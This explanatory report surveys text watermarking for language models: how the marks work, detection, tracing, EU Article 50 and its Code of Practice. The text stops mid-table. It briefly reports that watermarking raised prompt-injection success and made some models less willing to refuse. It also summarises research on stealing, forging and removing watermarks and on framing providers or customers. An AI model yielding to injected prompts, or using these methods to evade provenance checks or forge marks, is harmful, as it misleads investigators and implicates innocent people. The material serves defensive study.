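The green list makes some words more common than they would be without the watermark. A tournament can avoid this on average if every match has exactly two competitors.

Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 70% and word B 30%, and there is one round. Both candidates are A 49% of the time, both are B 9% of the time, and the other 42% of draws contain one of each. If the key gives A the higher score, A wins every mixed match and its chance rises to 91%. If the key favours B, A's chance falls to 49%. If the scores are equal, A's chance stays at 70%. Random scores favour A a quarter of the time, favour B a quarter of the time and tie the other half, so A's overall chance is

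$$0.25\times91\%+0.25\times49\%+0.5\times70\%=70\%.$$

A still appears at its usual rate overall, so only someone with the key can tell which way each choice leaned. With three competitors in the match, A's overall chance would be 67.9%, so larger matches distort the text. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for operators who need a stronger mark and can accept some loss of quality.

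This calculation covers one token. If the same four tokens come up again, they produce the same scores, and the tilts no longer average out. The main version of SynthID-Text therefore leaves a token unmarked when its context has already occurred, which extends the guarantee to a whole response. The guarantee does not hold across multiple responses, and replies to the same question are less varied than they would be without the mark.

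*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) argues that a guarantee for single replies is falsely reassuring because people usually exchange many messages with a model. Song and Shahabi prefer the stricter requirement that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the watermarked model from the original, however many questions they ask.

### The live test on Gemini

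According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Google tested whether users noticed a difference by serving a watermarking version of its Gemini model to part of the traffic and comparing its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked version. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference in the ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

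A test that large should have detected even a modest fall in satisfaction, at least among users who rate replies. It couldn't show whether replies had become more alike, because a user normally rates one reply without seeing what others received. It also tested quality, so it doesn't show how often a detector would recognise Gemini's text after people had used it.

### Who marks text in late 2026

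Google adopted SynthID-Text for Gemini after this test. Search Engine Journal reports that Google says the watermark covers text from the Gemini app and website. Google has also released the code, so other developers can mark text with their own keys. They can't use the code to check Gemini's text because they don't have Google's key.

Anthropic began marking text from new Claude models in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed supported models going back to Claude Opus 3. The mark may be unreliable on several of the older models if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

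OpenAI took longer to adopt a text watermark. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that the company had a working detector but worried about the effect on people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain. Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, citing Le Monde, reports that OpenAI switched it on in November. API customers can opt in for selected models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*.

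| Provider | Watermark | Text marked by default | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website | Public detector takes images, video and audio only |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, plus some business customers |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

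*Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally* describes Google's public detector, which can also recognise marks from several other companies. Ordinary teachers and pharmacists have no comparable detector for text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal began the family of methods that includes SynthID-Text, welcomed the EU law that requires marking. But he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective detectors for the public, according to *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026).

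### Why short, factual and code-like text carries little signal

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because the detector has fewer token choices to count. If 40% of the tokens are green, as in the earlier example, 200 tokens give a z-score of 4.9 but 50 tokens give only 2.4. More than one unmarked text in 100 would score that high by chance. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that OpenAI's detector recognises about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those twice as long. Editing the text lowers the detection rate sharply.

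With factual text, the problem is that the model often has only one good choice. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain. In Anthropic's example, a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work must follow "Principia" with "Mathematica". If that word has a probability of 99.9% and happens to be red, a $\delta$ of 2 raises the combined chance of the alternatives from 0.1% to at most 0.7%. In a tournament, nearly all the candidates would be "Mathematica", so it would win whatever the key.

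Computer code is full of such forced choices, and they weaken the evidence of a watermark. Suppose a 200-token program has only 40 tokens where the model had a real choice, and 24 of those are green. About 40 of the 160 forced tokens would also be green by chance, so the total of 64 gives a z-score of only 2.3. If the detector ignored the forced tokens, it would find 24 green ones where it expected ten, and the z-score would be 5.1. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) describes SWEET, which does this by marking and counting only the high-entropy tokens. The drawback is that the detector has to run a language model to identify those tokens.

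Mathematics and recipes are also hard for OpenAI's detector. Only the words the model chose carry the watermark, so proofread text has little of it and a translation has the full mark. Detection may become harder as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can also reduce the variety of their output.

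### From a model to an account

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write threatening letters. The police may want to know whether an AI wrote them, which company's model it was and whose account sent the request. A watermark with one key per company identifies only the company. A negative result doesn't mean a person wrote the letters, since another company's model would use a different key or no watermark. A company could identify which of its models was used by giving each one a separate key.

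To identify the account, the company could hide a message of several bits in the text, such as an account number. *WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues) describes one way to do this. At each step, the software ranks all tokens by probability and deals them into groups in turn. With four groups, the first, fifth and ninth tokens go into one group, the second, sixth and tenth into the next, and so on. The message is a string of digits from 0 to 3, and each digit corresponds to a group. A hash of the previous token and the key determines which digit of the message the next token will carry, and the software raises the logits of the tokens in the group matching that digit. Each group contains one of the four most likely tokens, so a reasonable word is usually available.

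The detector repeats the ranking, notes which group each token came from, and takes the most common group for each digit. A 20-bit message can identify about a million accounts and needs ten digits. A text of 200 tokens provides about 20 tokens per digit, so a few wrong ones don't change the result. But the detector has to run the model to rebuild the rankings, which depend partly on the prompt, and the police may not have the prompt. Park and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

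Alternatively, the company can mark each account's text with a different key and later try every key on the letter. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies this kind of tracing when users adjust their prompts based on earlier replies.

Instead of using a watermark, the company could search a log of its past replies. A search for overlapping passages can tolerate some editing, unlike the exact hash lookup in the three-layer design. Song and Shahabi treat a complete log, which they call a ledger, as the ideal standard for judging watermarks. Under this standard, an agreed rule determines which texts count as coming from a reply in the ledger, and a watermark detector gives a false positive when it flags a text that doesn't count.

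That is more demanding than the usual definition, which considers only text written without any influence from the key. Song and Shahabi argue that the usual definition is too narrow because many people now read, quote and edit marked text. A person who quotes two marked sentences in a long essay hasn't necessarily written an AI essay, and whether a detector should flag the essay depends on the rule. Song and Shahabi accept that direct access to a complete ledger is unrealistic and see watermarks as a practical substitute.

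### A million keys and one innocent letter

Tracing needs much stronger evidence than detection because it involves many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a company has a million accounts, each with its own key, and each key has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a text it didn't mark. The company tests a letter that no AI wrote. The expected number of false matches is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=1.$$

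On average, one innocent customer matches the letter, and there is a 63% chance of at least one match. Testing 1,000 such letters would produce about 1,000 false matches.

To keep the chance of any false match among a million keys below 1%, each key needs a false positive rate of about one in 100 million. With the green-list formula, this raises the required z-score from about 4.8 to 5.6. If 40% of the tokens in marked text are green, the average text would need about 260 tokens to reach the higher score, up from 190. A letter can be that long, but a short message can't. Rough approximations are also less reliable at this scale. For a text with a z-score of 4.9, the normal curve gives about 0.5 expected false matches among the million keys, while the exact calculation gives 2.2.

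Hidden account numbers have the same problem, because a detector that takes the most common group for each digit will extract some number even from unmarked text. With a million accounts and 20-bit numbers, about 95% of possible numbers belong to a real customer. With 40-bit numbers, a random result would match a real account about one time in a million, but each digit would get half as many votes. The detector should also check that the votes agree more strongly than chance would explain.

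The company can reduce the risk of a false match by testing fewer accounts. If other evidence has narrowed the search to 50 customers, a false positive rate of one in a million gives a 0.005% chance of a false match. The company could then compare the letter with any replies it has stored for the matching customer.

### Detection without handing over the key

Providers restrict their detectors partly because anyone who has the key can also remove or forge the watermark. A provider can instead run the detector as an online service, but users then have to send it their text and trust its answer. The multi-detector watermark of 2024 lets several chosen parties detect the mark, but still not everyone.

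Fairoze, Garg and Jha designed a text watermark that anyone can check with a public key. The provider signs part of a reply with a secret key and encodes the digital signature in the word choices that follow. The Berkeley dissertation *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* calls this the first publicly detectable and unforgeable watermark for language models. The watermark is vulnerable to editing because changing the signed words invalidates the signature.

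Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs, the kind FlashProve uses, to a green-list watermark. The provider publishes a commitment to its secret lists. When someone submits a text, the provider returns a proof that the text contains enough green tokens, that each token belongs to the list claimed for it, and that nobody has added or removed any tokens. The reader can check the proof without learning the lists.

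In Nethermind's own benchmarks, making and checking the proofs took 305 to 455 milliseconds for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens on a desktop processor. FlashProve is far slower, but it proves that particular weights produced the reply, while Nethermind's proof covers only the count of green tokens.

The provider still has to generate the proof, so the public can verify an answer but can't run the test without it. A provider could refuse an awkward request, and it would see every text people asked about.

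### The privacy cost of tracing

A searchable log requires the provider to store every conversation, including the pharmacist's questions about patients. Dathathri and colleagues give this as one reason to use watermarks. With a watermark that identifies the user, the provider doesn't need to store the text, but everything the user publishes carries the identifier. Whoever holds the keys could link an anonymous complaint about an employer to the account that drafted it, perhaps years later, or tell that two anonymous posts came from the same person.

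Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users or reveal their prompts either, according to Engadget. These are sensible choices for services with millions of law-abiding users, but they mean that the watermarks can't trace text to an account, which a layered defence might require. An investigator would have to rely on whatever logs the provider keeps.

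Even a correct trace leads only to an account, and the account holder may not have generated the text. If someone uses a stolen API key, as in the Azure OpenAI case, the trace leads to the customer it was stolen from. With the pharmacist's assistant, the trace would lead to the software company, which would need its own records to identify the user who sent the request.

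## How text watermarks are removed, forged and misread

A forged watermark can lead an investigator to the wrong customer even if no API key was stolen, because a forger may need only ordinary replies from the model. Someone with a marked text can also remove the watermark and pass the text off as their own.

### A cheap attack in 2024

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) tested an attacker with roughly the access of a paying customer. The attacker could send prompts and read the watermarked replies, but had no key, no detector and no unwatermarked text from the same model. The researchers assumed the attacker knew which watermarking scheme the provider used and had a small open model to write with.

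The attacker collected 30,000 replies, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and used them to estimate which tokens the secret key made more likely. The attack mainly targeted a version of the green-list watermark that bases each list on several neighbouring tokens. Researchers had considered this version safe from forgery.

A forged text counted as a success if GPT-4 rated it well and a detector identified it as watermarked, with the detector set to wrongly flag only one innocent text in 1,000. Between 80% and 86% of the forgeries succeeded, depending on the watermarked model and the writing task. The low false positive rate didn't prevent this, because it only measures how often the detector flags text by people who aren't trying to imitate the watermark. The results were nearly the same when the attack used a third as many replies from the watermarked model.

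The stolen estimate also helped with removal. On long texts, a rewording program removed the mark at most 3% of the time on its own, but 76% to 90% of the time when guided by the estimate. Many researchers had thought that a watermark could trade some resistance to forgery for resistance to removal. In this experiment, an attacker with the estimate could both forge and remove the mark.

The experiment is dated in some respects. The watermarked models had only 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company using a text watermark at the time. They also didn't test SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic now rely on.

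*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark-stealing attack that adjusts its strategy as it writes each text. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that SynthID-Text's average score becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds grows, and report an attack that completely breaks the system without inside access. Later rounds carry less evidence than early ones, so a plain average can dilute the signal. A detector that gives the early rounds more weight might be more robust.

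Simple rewording does less damage. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran SynthID-Text on two small models with the detector set to a 1% false positive rate. A rewording program removed the mark from 9–15% of texts, and translation into French and back removed it from 4–6%. However, their version hashed only one preceding token instead of four, which makes the mark harder to remove.

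### Framing a provider or a customer

If someone removes a watermark, the investigator has to look for other evidence. A forged watermark is worse for tracing because it points to an innocent party. Jovanović and colleagues used an open model that rarely refused harmful requests, and forged a 13-billion-parameter model's watermark on its answers. The watermarked model itself refused all of those requests, yet 87% of the forgeries carried its watermark convincingly. A provider could therefore be blamed for text that its own model had refused to write.

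When a watermark identifies a user, a forged one could implicate a particular person. *ARGH-Mark*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, hides a user or model number in the text so that a regulator can read it and punish illegal behaviour. The method adds error-correcting bits to the number, and its robustness tests cover deleted, added and replaced tokens. Error correction is useful when an honest user edits a text, but it would also repair a forger's mistakes. All users share the same word lists, and the number determines which half of the vocabulary gets the boost at each position. A thief who learned the lists could therefore, in principle, write any user's number into a text.

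Giving each account its own key is safer, because a thief's own replies would then reveal only the thief's key. To frame another customer, the thief would need a supply of that customer's marked text. In experiments reported in *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), a forger with 100 marked texts succeeded at most 9% of the time, while one with 10,000 succeeded up to 79% of the time. Few private customers have published that much. But the software company behind the pharmacist's assistant sends replies to everyone who uses its product, and a malicious user could collect thousands of them, all marked with the company's key.

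Once people know that watermarks can be forged, a guilty customer can also claim to be a victim of forgery. The provider's logs might settle the matter if it kept them.

### Marks that survive editing

Some forgeries don't require knowing the key. Suppose the assistant warns the pharmacist not to give two drugs together, and someone deletes the word "not" before passing the reply on. Almost every other token is unchanged, so the detector still finds a strong watermark and the altered advice appears to come from the model. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. It works because the watermark survives editing, which also makes it hard to remove.

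How well a mark survives depends on how much preceding text determines each word list. A position keeps its signal only if the token and all of its context are unchanged. If an editor replaces a share $e$ of the tokens at random and each list depends on the previous $h$ tokens, the surviving share is about

$$(1-e)^{h+1}.$$

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 81% of positions intact when each list depends on one preceding token, 59% when it depends on four, and 0.5% when it depends on fifty. A short context therefore suits tracing, while a long one suits detecting changes and gives a thief far more lists to learn, so the context length of a single watermark is a compromise between these aims.

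### Several keys against a forger

Aremu and colleagues' defence, from July 2025, makes the key harder to learn. The provider holds several keys and picks one at random for each reply. The detector tries them all, and treats the text as unmarked if none matches and as genuine if exactly one does. A match with two or more keys suggests that a forger has learned a mixture of them. Using several keys may not be enough without this last rule, because Jovanović and colleagues had already reported successful forgeries against a server with several keys.

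On one set of harmful requests, 68% to 80% of forgeries succeeded without the defence, depending on the watermark, compared with 15% to 26% when the provider used four keys. When the provider also chose at random among four kinds of watermark, the rate fell to 9%. The detector missed up to 3% of genuinely watermarked texts.

Aremu and colleagues say that the success rate approaches a limit of $1/r$ for $r$ keys, but the theorem they prove is weaker. If a forged text has the same chance $\alpha$ of matching each key, and the matches are independent, the chance of matching exactly one is

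$$r\alpha(1-\alpha)^{r-1}\le\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}.$$

For four keys the right-hand side is about 42%, and it never falls below 37% however many keys the provider adds. The measured rates are lower, but they come from particular attacks, and the theorem can't guarantee them.

The defence depends on the forger not knowing which key marked which reply. In the main tests, the attacker knew the watermarking method and its settings, but not that the provider used several keys. Aremu and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who had labelled examples from each key. The forgeries succeeded 59% of the time with 2,000 examples and 65% with 20,000. A real attacker probably couldn't get such labels directly, but might find another way to sort the replies by key.

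The rule could also flag text that nobody forged. If a student pastes two long replies into one essay, there is a 75% chance that the provider used different keys for them. The detector could then find both keys and report a forgery.

### A robust mark beside a fragile one

Feng and colleagues' design, Cocktail, puts two watermarks in the same words. The robust one depends on a single preceding token and shows where the text came from. The fragile one depends on everything written so far, so a change near the beginning disrupts it for the rest of the text. Both use SynthID-Text's tournament, with some rounds assigned to each mark. The detector first looks for the robust mark:

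| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Intact |
| Present | Missing | Tampered |
| Missing | Not considered | No watermark |

In the tests, an editor replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random, or changed a limited number of words to reverse the text's sentiment. Cocktail flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, with a 1% false alarm rate on unaltered ones. Feng and colleagues also tried detecting tampering from a drop in a single watermark's score. The best of the four watermarks they tested caught 23.1% of the altered texts, and SynthID-Text caught no more than 13%.

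The operator can favor the robust or the fragile mark by giving it more rounds. In one set of tests, the detector could still attribute 82% of reworded texts when the two marks had equal numbers of rounds, and 92.4% when there were four robust rounds for every fragile one. With that change, detection of reversed sentiment fell only from 99.4% to 97.2%.

To keep changes that nobody can see from affecting either mark, Feng and colleagues' software first removes invisible characters, tidies spaces and replaces look-alike letters with standard ones. An earlier design, Bileve, signed the tokens themselves. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Bileve rejected 91.1% of unaltered texts because splitting a delivered text back into tokens doesn't always reproduce the original tokens.

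The assumed attacker knows how Cocktail works but not its keys, and starts from a genuine marked text. A more careful attacker might change only one word near the end, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits to the last few tokens barely affect the fragile mark. The problem could extend further back, since changing one word two-thirds of the way through, such as the dose in a long reply about a drug, leaves about two-thirds of the fragile signal in place.

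A "tampered" verdict doesn't imply malice either. Correcting a typing error breaks the fragile mark, and so does quoting a reply from the middle, because the earlier text is missing. Feng and colleagues argue that the fragile mark is also hard to steal, so a forger who learned only the robust one would produce text that the detector labels as tampered. They didn't test this. Even if they are right, the verdict would still name the provider as the original source when its model wrote none of the text.

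### Can any watermark resist removal?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a strong watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously reducing the quality of the text. A weak watermark only has to resist specified changes, such as a limited number of edits.

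Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the marked reply and $Q$ a measure of quality. The attacker wants a reply $y'$ in which the detector finds no watermark and for which

$$Q(x,y')\ge Q(x,y).$$

The new reply doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. A student who wants to hide that they used a chatbot needs an essay that would get the same grade, but the essay can make different points.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge a reply's quality and make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving it. It also assumes that enough of these changes can turn any good reply into any other. After many changes, the text no longer depends on the original reply or the secret key, so the detector flags it no more often than unwatermarked text. A low false positive rate protects innocent writers, but it also means that almost all good replies are unmarked, so the attacker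 can reach many replies that the detector won't flag.

The number of changes is the practical difficulty. It is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-g}\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon},$$

where $g$ measures how slowly the text loses its connection to the original, $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the least likely reply, and $\epsilon$ is how much influence of the starting text may remain. If $g$ is 0.9, the first factor is 10, but if it is 0.9999, the factor is 10,000. Nobody can calculate $g$ for real text, because there are far too many possible replies.

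Zhang and colleagues also built the attack and tested it on three watermarks in a 7-billion-parameter model. On average, the green-list score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to distinguish the text from unmarked writing at the usual 5% limit. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the originals, but that comparison excluded texts in which the mark survived.

A larger test found the assumptions much harder to meet. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) edited replies from a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1,000 times each. They asked the same model which of two starting texts each result came from, and passed the cases it got wrong to two other models. If the edits had erased all connection to the original, the answers would have been no better than guesses. The models eventually identified the right starting text in all 4,555 tests.

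That is strong evidence that the edited texts hadn't reached the state the proof requires, but weaker evidence that the watermark survived, since an essay can keep its outline after an editor replaces most of its words. The removal rates are more informative. The attacks removed the mark 26.1% of the time, but only 10.5% of the time once people checked that the text was still as good.

Judging quality was difficult too. The best automatic judge scored 77.4% on a combined measure of accuracy but was too expensive to use throughout an attack. The judge that guided the attacks scored about 70%. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that better models would make their assumptions easier to satisfy, and a current model might well judge better than one from 2024. The theorem can be correct even if removal is difficult today, because it doesn't imply that removal takes little effort.

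The published removal rates differ so much mainly because the attackers had different advantages.

| Test | What the attacker used | Texts that lost the mark and stayed usable |
|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | Rewording program alone | 0% to 3% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | Rewording program and an estimate from 30,000 replies | 76% to 90% |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Repeated edits and an automatic quality judge | 26.1%, or 10.5% after human review |

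Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to remain useful, for instance to keep model-written text out of training data or to make cheating less convenient, but they don't expect them to stop a determined attacker.

### Open weights without the mark

Anyone who has a model's weights can generate text without a green-list or SynthID-Text watermark, because the serving software, not the weights, adds these watermarks. Someone running an open-weight model or stolen weights controls that software and can leave out the watermarking step.

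The developer could try to put the pattern into the weights by training the model on marked text. Huang and colleagues showed in experiments that a model can learn a faint preference for the pattern this way, but further training might weaken it.

Open weights can also help a forger attack a hosted version of the same model, because the forger can use them to generate unmarked text for comparison. In Aremu and colleagues' tests with 10,000 marked samples and a single key, attackers succeeded 79% of the time with the provider's own model and 63% with a smaller substitute.

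A spammer with an open model that writes well enough has no reason to spend money removing another model's watermark, so a company can learn only a limited amount about misuse from removal tests. Watermarks mostly help catch people who use a hosted service and don't bother to hide it.

### Does a watermark change what the model does?

A watermark that readers can't notice might still affect a program. A model working as an agent calls tools by writing their names and settings, so one different token can select the wrong tool. The security company Lasso Security tested this in 2026. Watermarking reduced accuracy, though not dramatically, in six of seven models on BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool use, according to the Czech trade magazine Computertrends.

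Lasso also tested safety and found that watermarking had little effect on how models handled plainly harmful requests, but raised the success rate of prompt injection, the use of hostile prompts to manipulate the model. Some models became less willing to refuse.

A fall in six models out of seven is limited evidence that the watermark had an effect. If it had none and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least six would fall about 6% of the time. Computertrends doesn't give the size of the changes, the name of the watermarking method or the number of times Lasso repeated each test.

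To isolate the watermark's effect, a tester would have to run the same model on the same tasks and keep every other setting the same, including temperature, which controls randomness. Many tests of tool use make the model always choose its most likely token, but these watermarks need some randomness. If Lasso compared marked replies with unmarked replies generated that way, the added randomness could explain the lower scores. A good test would also try several keys and compare two unmarked runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

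Even a watermark that leaves average probabilities unchanged could plausibly affect whether a model refuses, though. Suppose a model responding to a malicious instruction is 90% likely to start by refusing and 10% likely to start by complying. In a single SynthID-Text round, the chance of complying rises to 19% if the key favours complying and falls to 1% if it favours refusing. The same key and context always shift the probabilities in the same way, so an attacker who found a wording that made compliance more likely could reuse it.

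Watermarking can change the results of individual tool calls without affecting the overall score. If it breaks 30 calls in a test of 1,000 and fixes 30 others, accuracy stays the same but 60 calls have different results. Lasso saw some calls fail and others begin to work. Google's live test of Gemini measured whether users liked the replies, so it couldn't have detected these changes.

Safety test results for the unmarked model may not hold for the watermarked one that customers use, so an operator should test tool use and resistance to prompt injection with the watermark switched on. It might also leave the watermark out of tool calls, which people rarely read. How the watermark tilts word choice depends on its key, so the operator would have reason to repeat the tests whenever it changes the key.

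## The European Union's rules on marking AI output

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to mark text, images, audio and video that AI generates. An operator can therefore no longer leave the watermark out of most text that people read, though it may be free to leave it out of an agent's tool calls. A voluntary code that accompanies the law calls for two different marks on most files, because its drafters concluded that no single technique was good enough.

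### Who has to mark what

Article 50(2), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to mark their output in a machine-readable format and ensure that people can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take costs and the state of the art into account.

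*EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Act with the Commission's guidelines, explains the four tests. Marking is effective if people can find the marks and learn from them that AI was involved. It is reliable if the detector can tell AI output from other material across many kinds of content, and robust if the detector can still do so under varying conditions, such as after editing. It is interoperable if marks and detectors work across companies' systems.

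The Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the pharmacist's case, the provider is the software company, even though another company runs the model. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use the output inside it. The hospital is a "deployer", with a separate duty to put visible labels on deepfakes and some published text.

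The duty doesn't apply to standard editing or to changes that don't substantially alter the input's meaning. This exempts spelling correctors but not tools that summarise or translate. The Commission also excludes source code, very short strings and output that only machines will read, and allows a narrow exemption for some business uses. Some of the excluded outputs, such as code and tool calls, are among the hardest to watermark.

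Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose supplier also provides the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for systems built into very large platforms or search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. No fine under Article 50(2) and no independent study of compliance seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the second deadline had only recently passed.

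### What the code of practice adds

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what signatories should do. The first layer of marking is signed metadata, a label stored in the file beside the content, and the second is a watermark within the content.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark | Who can use the detector |
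|---|---|---|---|
| Image, audio or video | Yes | Yes | Anyone who may see or hear it |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes | Anyone who may read it |
| Plain text over 200 tokens | Not possible | Yes | Possibly only verified experts |
| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required | Nothing to detect |

Signatories may also log their output or keep searchable fingerprints of it, but they can't rely on these methods alone. The Code does not generally commit them to keeping prompts. An investigator trying to trace a text to an account may therefore find that a compliant company has no record of it.

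Every signatory must offer a free detector, although signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests. The detector must delete submitted content immediately after checking it. On request, it must provide a signed report with the time and a hash of the content, so that someone can later prove what result the detector gave for an exact text.

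The experts who can use a restricted text detector include regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A school could therefore ask for access even if an individual teacher could not. Bontcheva and colleagues intend the restriction to last only until text detection becomes more reliable.

The law firm William Fry notes that AI systems under free and open-source licences remain fully subject to Article 50. But the duty applies to finished systems, so a developer that releases only weights may have no formal duty to mark anything. The Code encourages such developers to build in a watermark. It also asks signatories to prohibit users from removing metadata, though for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough.

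Signing the Code is voluntary. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the marking section and the rest only the section on visible labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the marking section. xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. A company that doesn't sign must show the authorities that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission has judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't prove that a company complies.

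### A signed label, step by step

Bontcheva and colleagues don't name a format for the metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, thinks only one technology fits: the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an initiative led by Adobe and Microsoft. For an image, it works like this:

1. The generator writes a record stating that AI made the image.
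2. It hashes the image data and adds the hash, which ties the record to that image.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. A separate service can add a trusted timestamp.
4. It stores the signed record inside the image file.
5. Later, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks that it trusts whoever issued the certificate.

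An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record and keep the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

An attacker can't alter this metadata without breaking its signature, but can delete all of it, so ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, overstates its security by calling it "tamperproof". Without the metadata, the file looks like one that was never marked. The metadata can also be lost by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without it, many websites discard it when they compress an uploaded picture, and copying a paragraph out of a PDF doesn't copy the file's metadata.

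The signature is also reliable only if the key stays secret. A program that generates images on a customer's own computer has to sign them there, where the customer may be able to extract the key and sign other images with it. The Code therefore relaxes its rule on protecting keys for programs that run locally. A label from such a program is weaker evidence than one signed on the company's own servers.

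### One leaflet through both layers

Suppose the software company behind the pharmacist's assistant also offers a tool that writes patient leaflets. The tool produces a PDF with an illustration of an inhaler and a 250-token paragraph on how to use it. If the company follows the Code, the illustration and the paragraph both start with two layers of marking.

| What happens | Marks left on the illustration | Marks left on the paragraph |
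|---|---|---|
| The PDF reaches a patient unchanged | Signed metadata and watermark | Signed metadata and watermark |
| The patient screenshots the picture and pastes the paragraph into an email | Watermark | Watermark |
| Someone crops the picture and rewords the paragraph | Watermark, if it is robust enough | Watermark, probably weaker |
| Someone quotes two sentences | Not applicable | Usually too little to detect |
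| Someone recreates both with an unmarked model | Probably none | Probably none |

Signed metadata provides nearly certain evidence but is easily lost, whereas a watermark survives copying but provides only statistical evidence. The two layers complement each other well because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason unless someone tries to remove both.

Plain text doesn't have this advantage. If the assistant had shown the paragraph in a chat window, it would have had only the watermark from the start. The person who receives the email will also find the paragraph harder to check than the picture, because the picture's detector should be open to the public, while the one for text may be limited to experts.

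### Tests without a pass mark

Signatories must measure how often their detectors are wrong, on their own output and on other material. They must also test whether marks withstand ordinary changes, such as compression, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, and deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, so two companies could both report that they comply while one wrongly flags ten times as many human writers as the other. Until the field agrees on benchmarks, companies can use their own tests, subject to review by the authorities.

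Some of the robustness tests also conflict. A text watermark should survive paraphrasing, but the solution should also reveal when someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where a text came from. Feng and colleagues' pairing of a robust watermark with a fragile one might satisfy both requirements, but the Code doesn't require it.

Interoperability could increase false alarms. At present, someone with a suspicious text may have to try each company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier, for example by sending a query to several detectors or by adding a public "signpost" that shows which one to use. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human-written text is about 18%. A signpost would avoid most of these extra checks, but in plain text it would also have to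 survive editing.

Shared watermarks are another way to reduce the number of detectors. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google has worked with on marking. A shared system would be simpler for the public, but if the companies also shared a key, anyone who stole it could forge every company's mark.

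### California and China

California and China have chosen different combinations of marks.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
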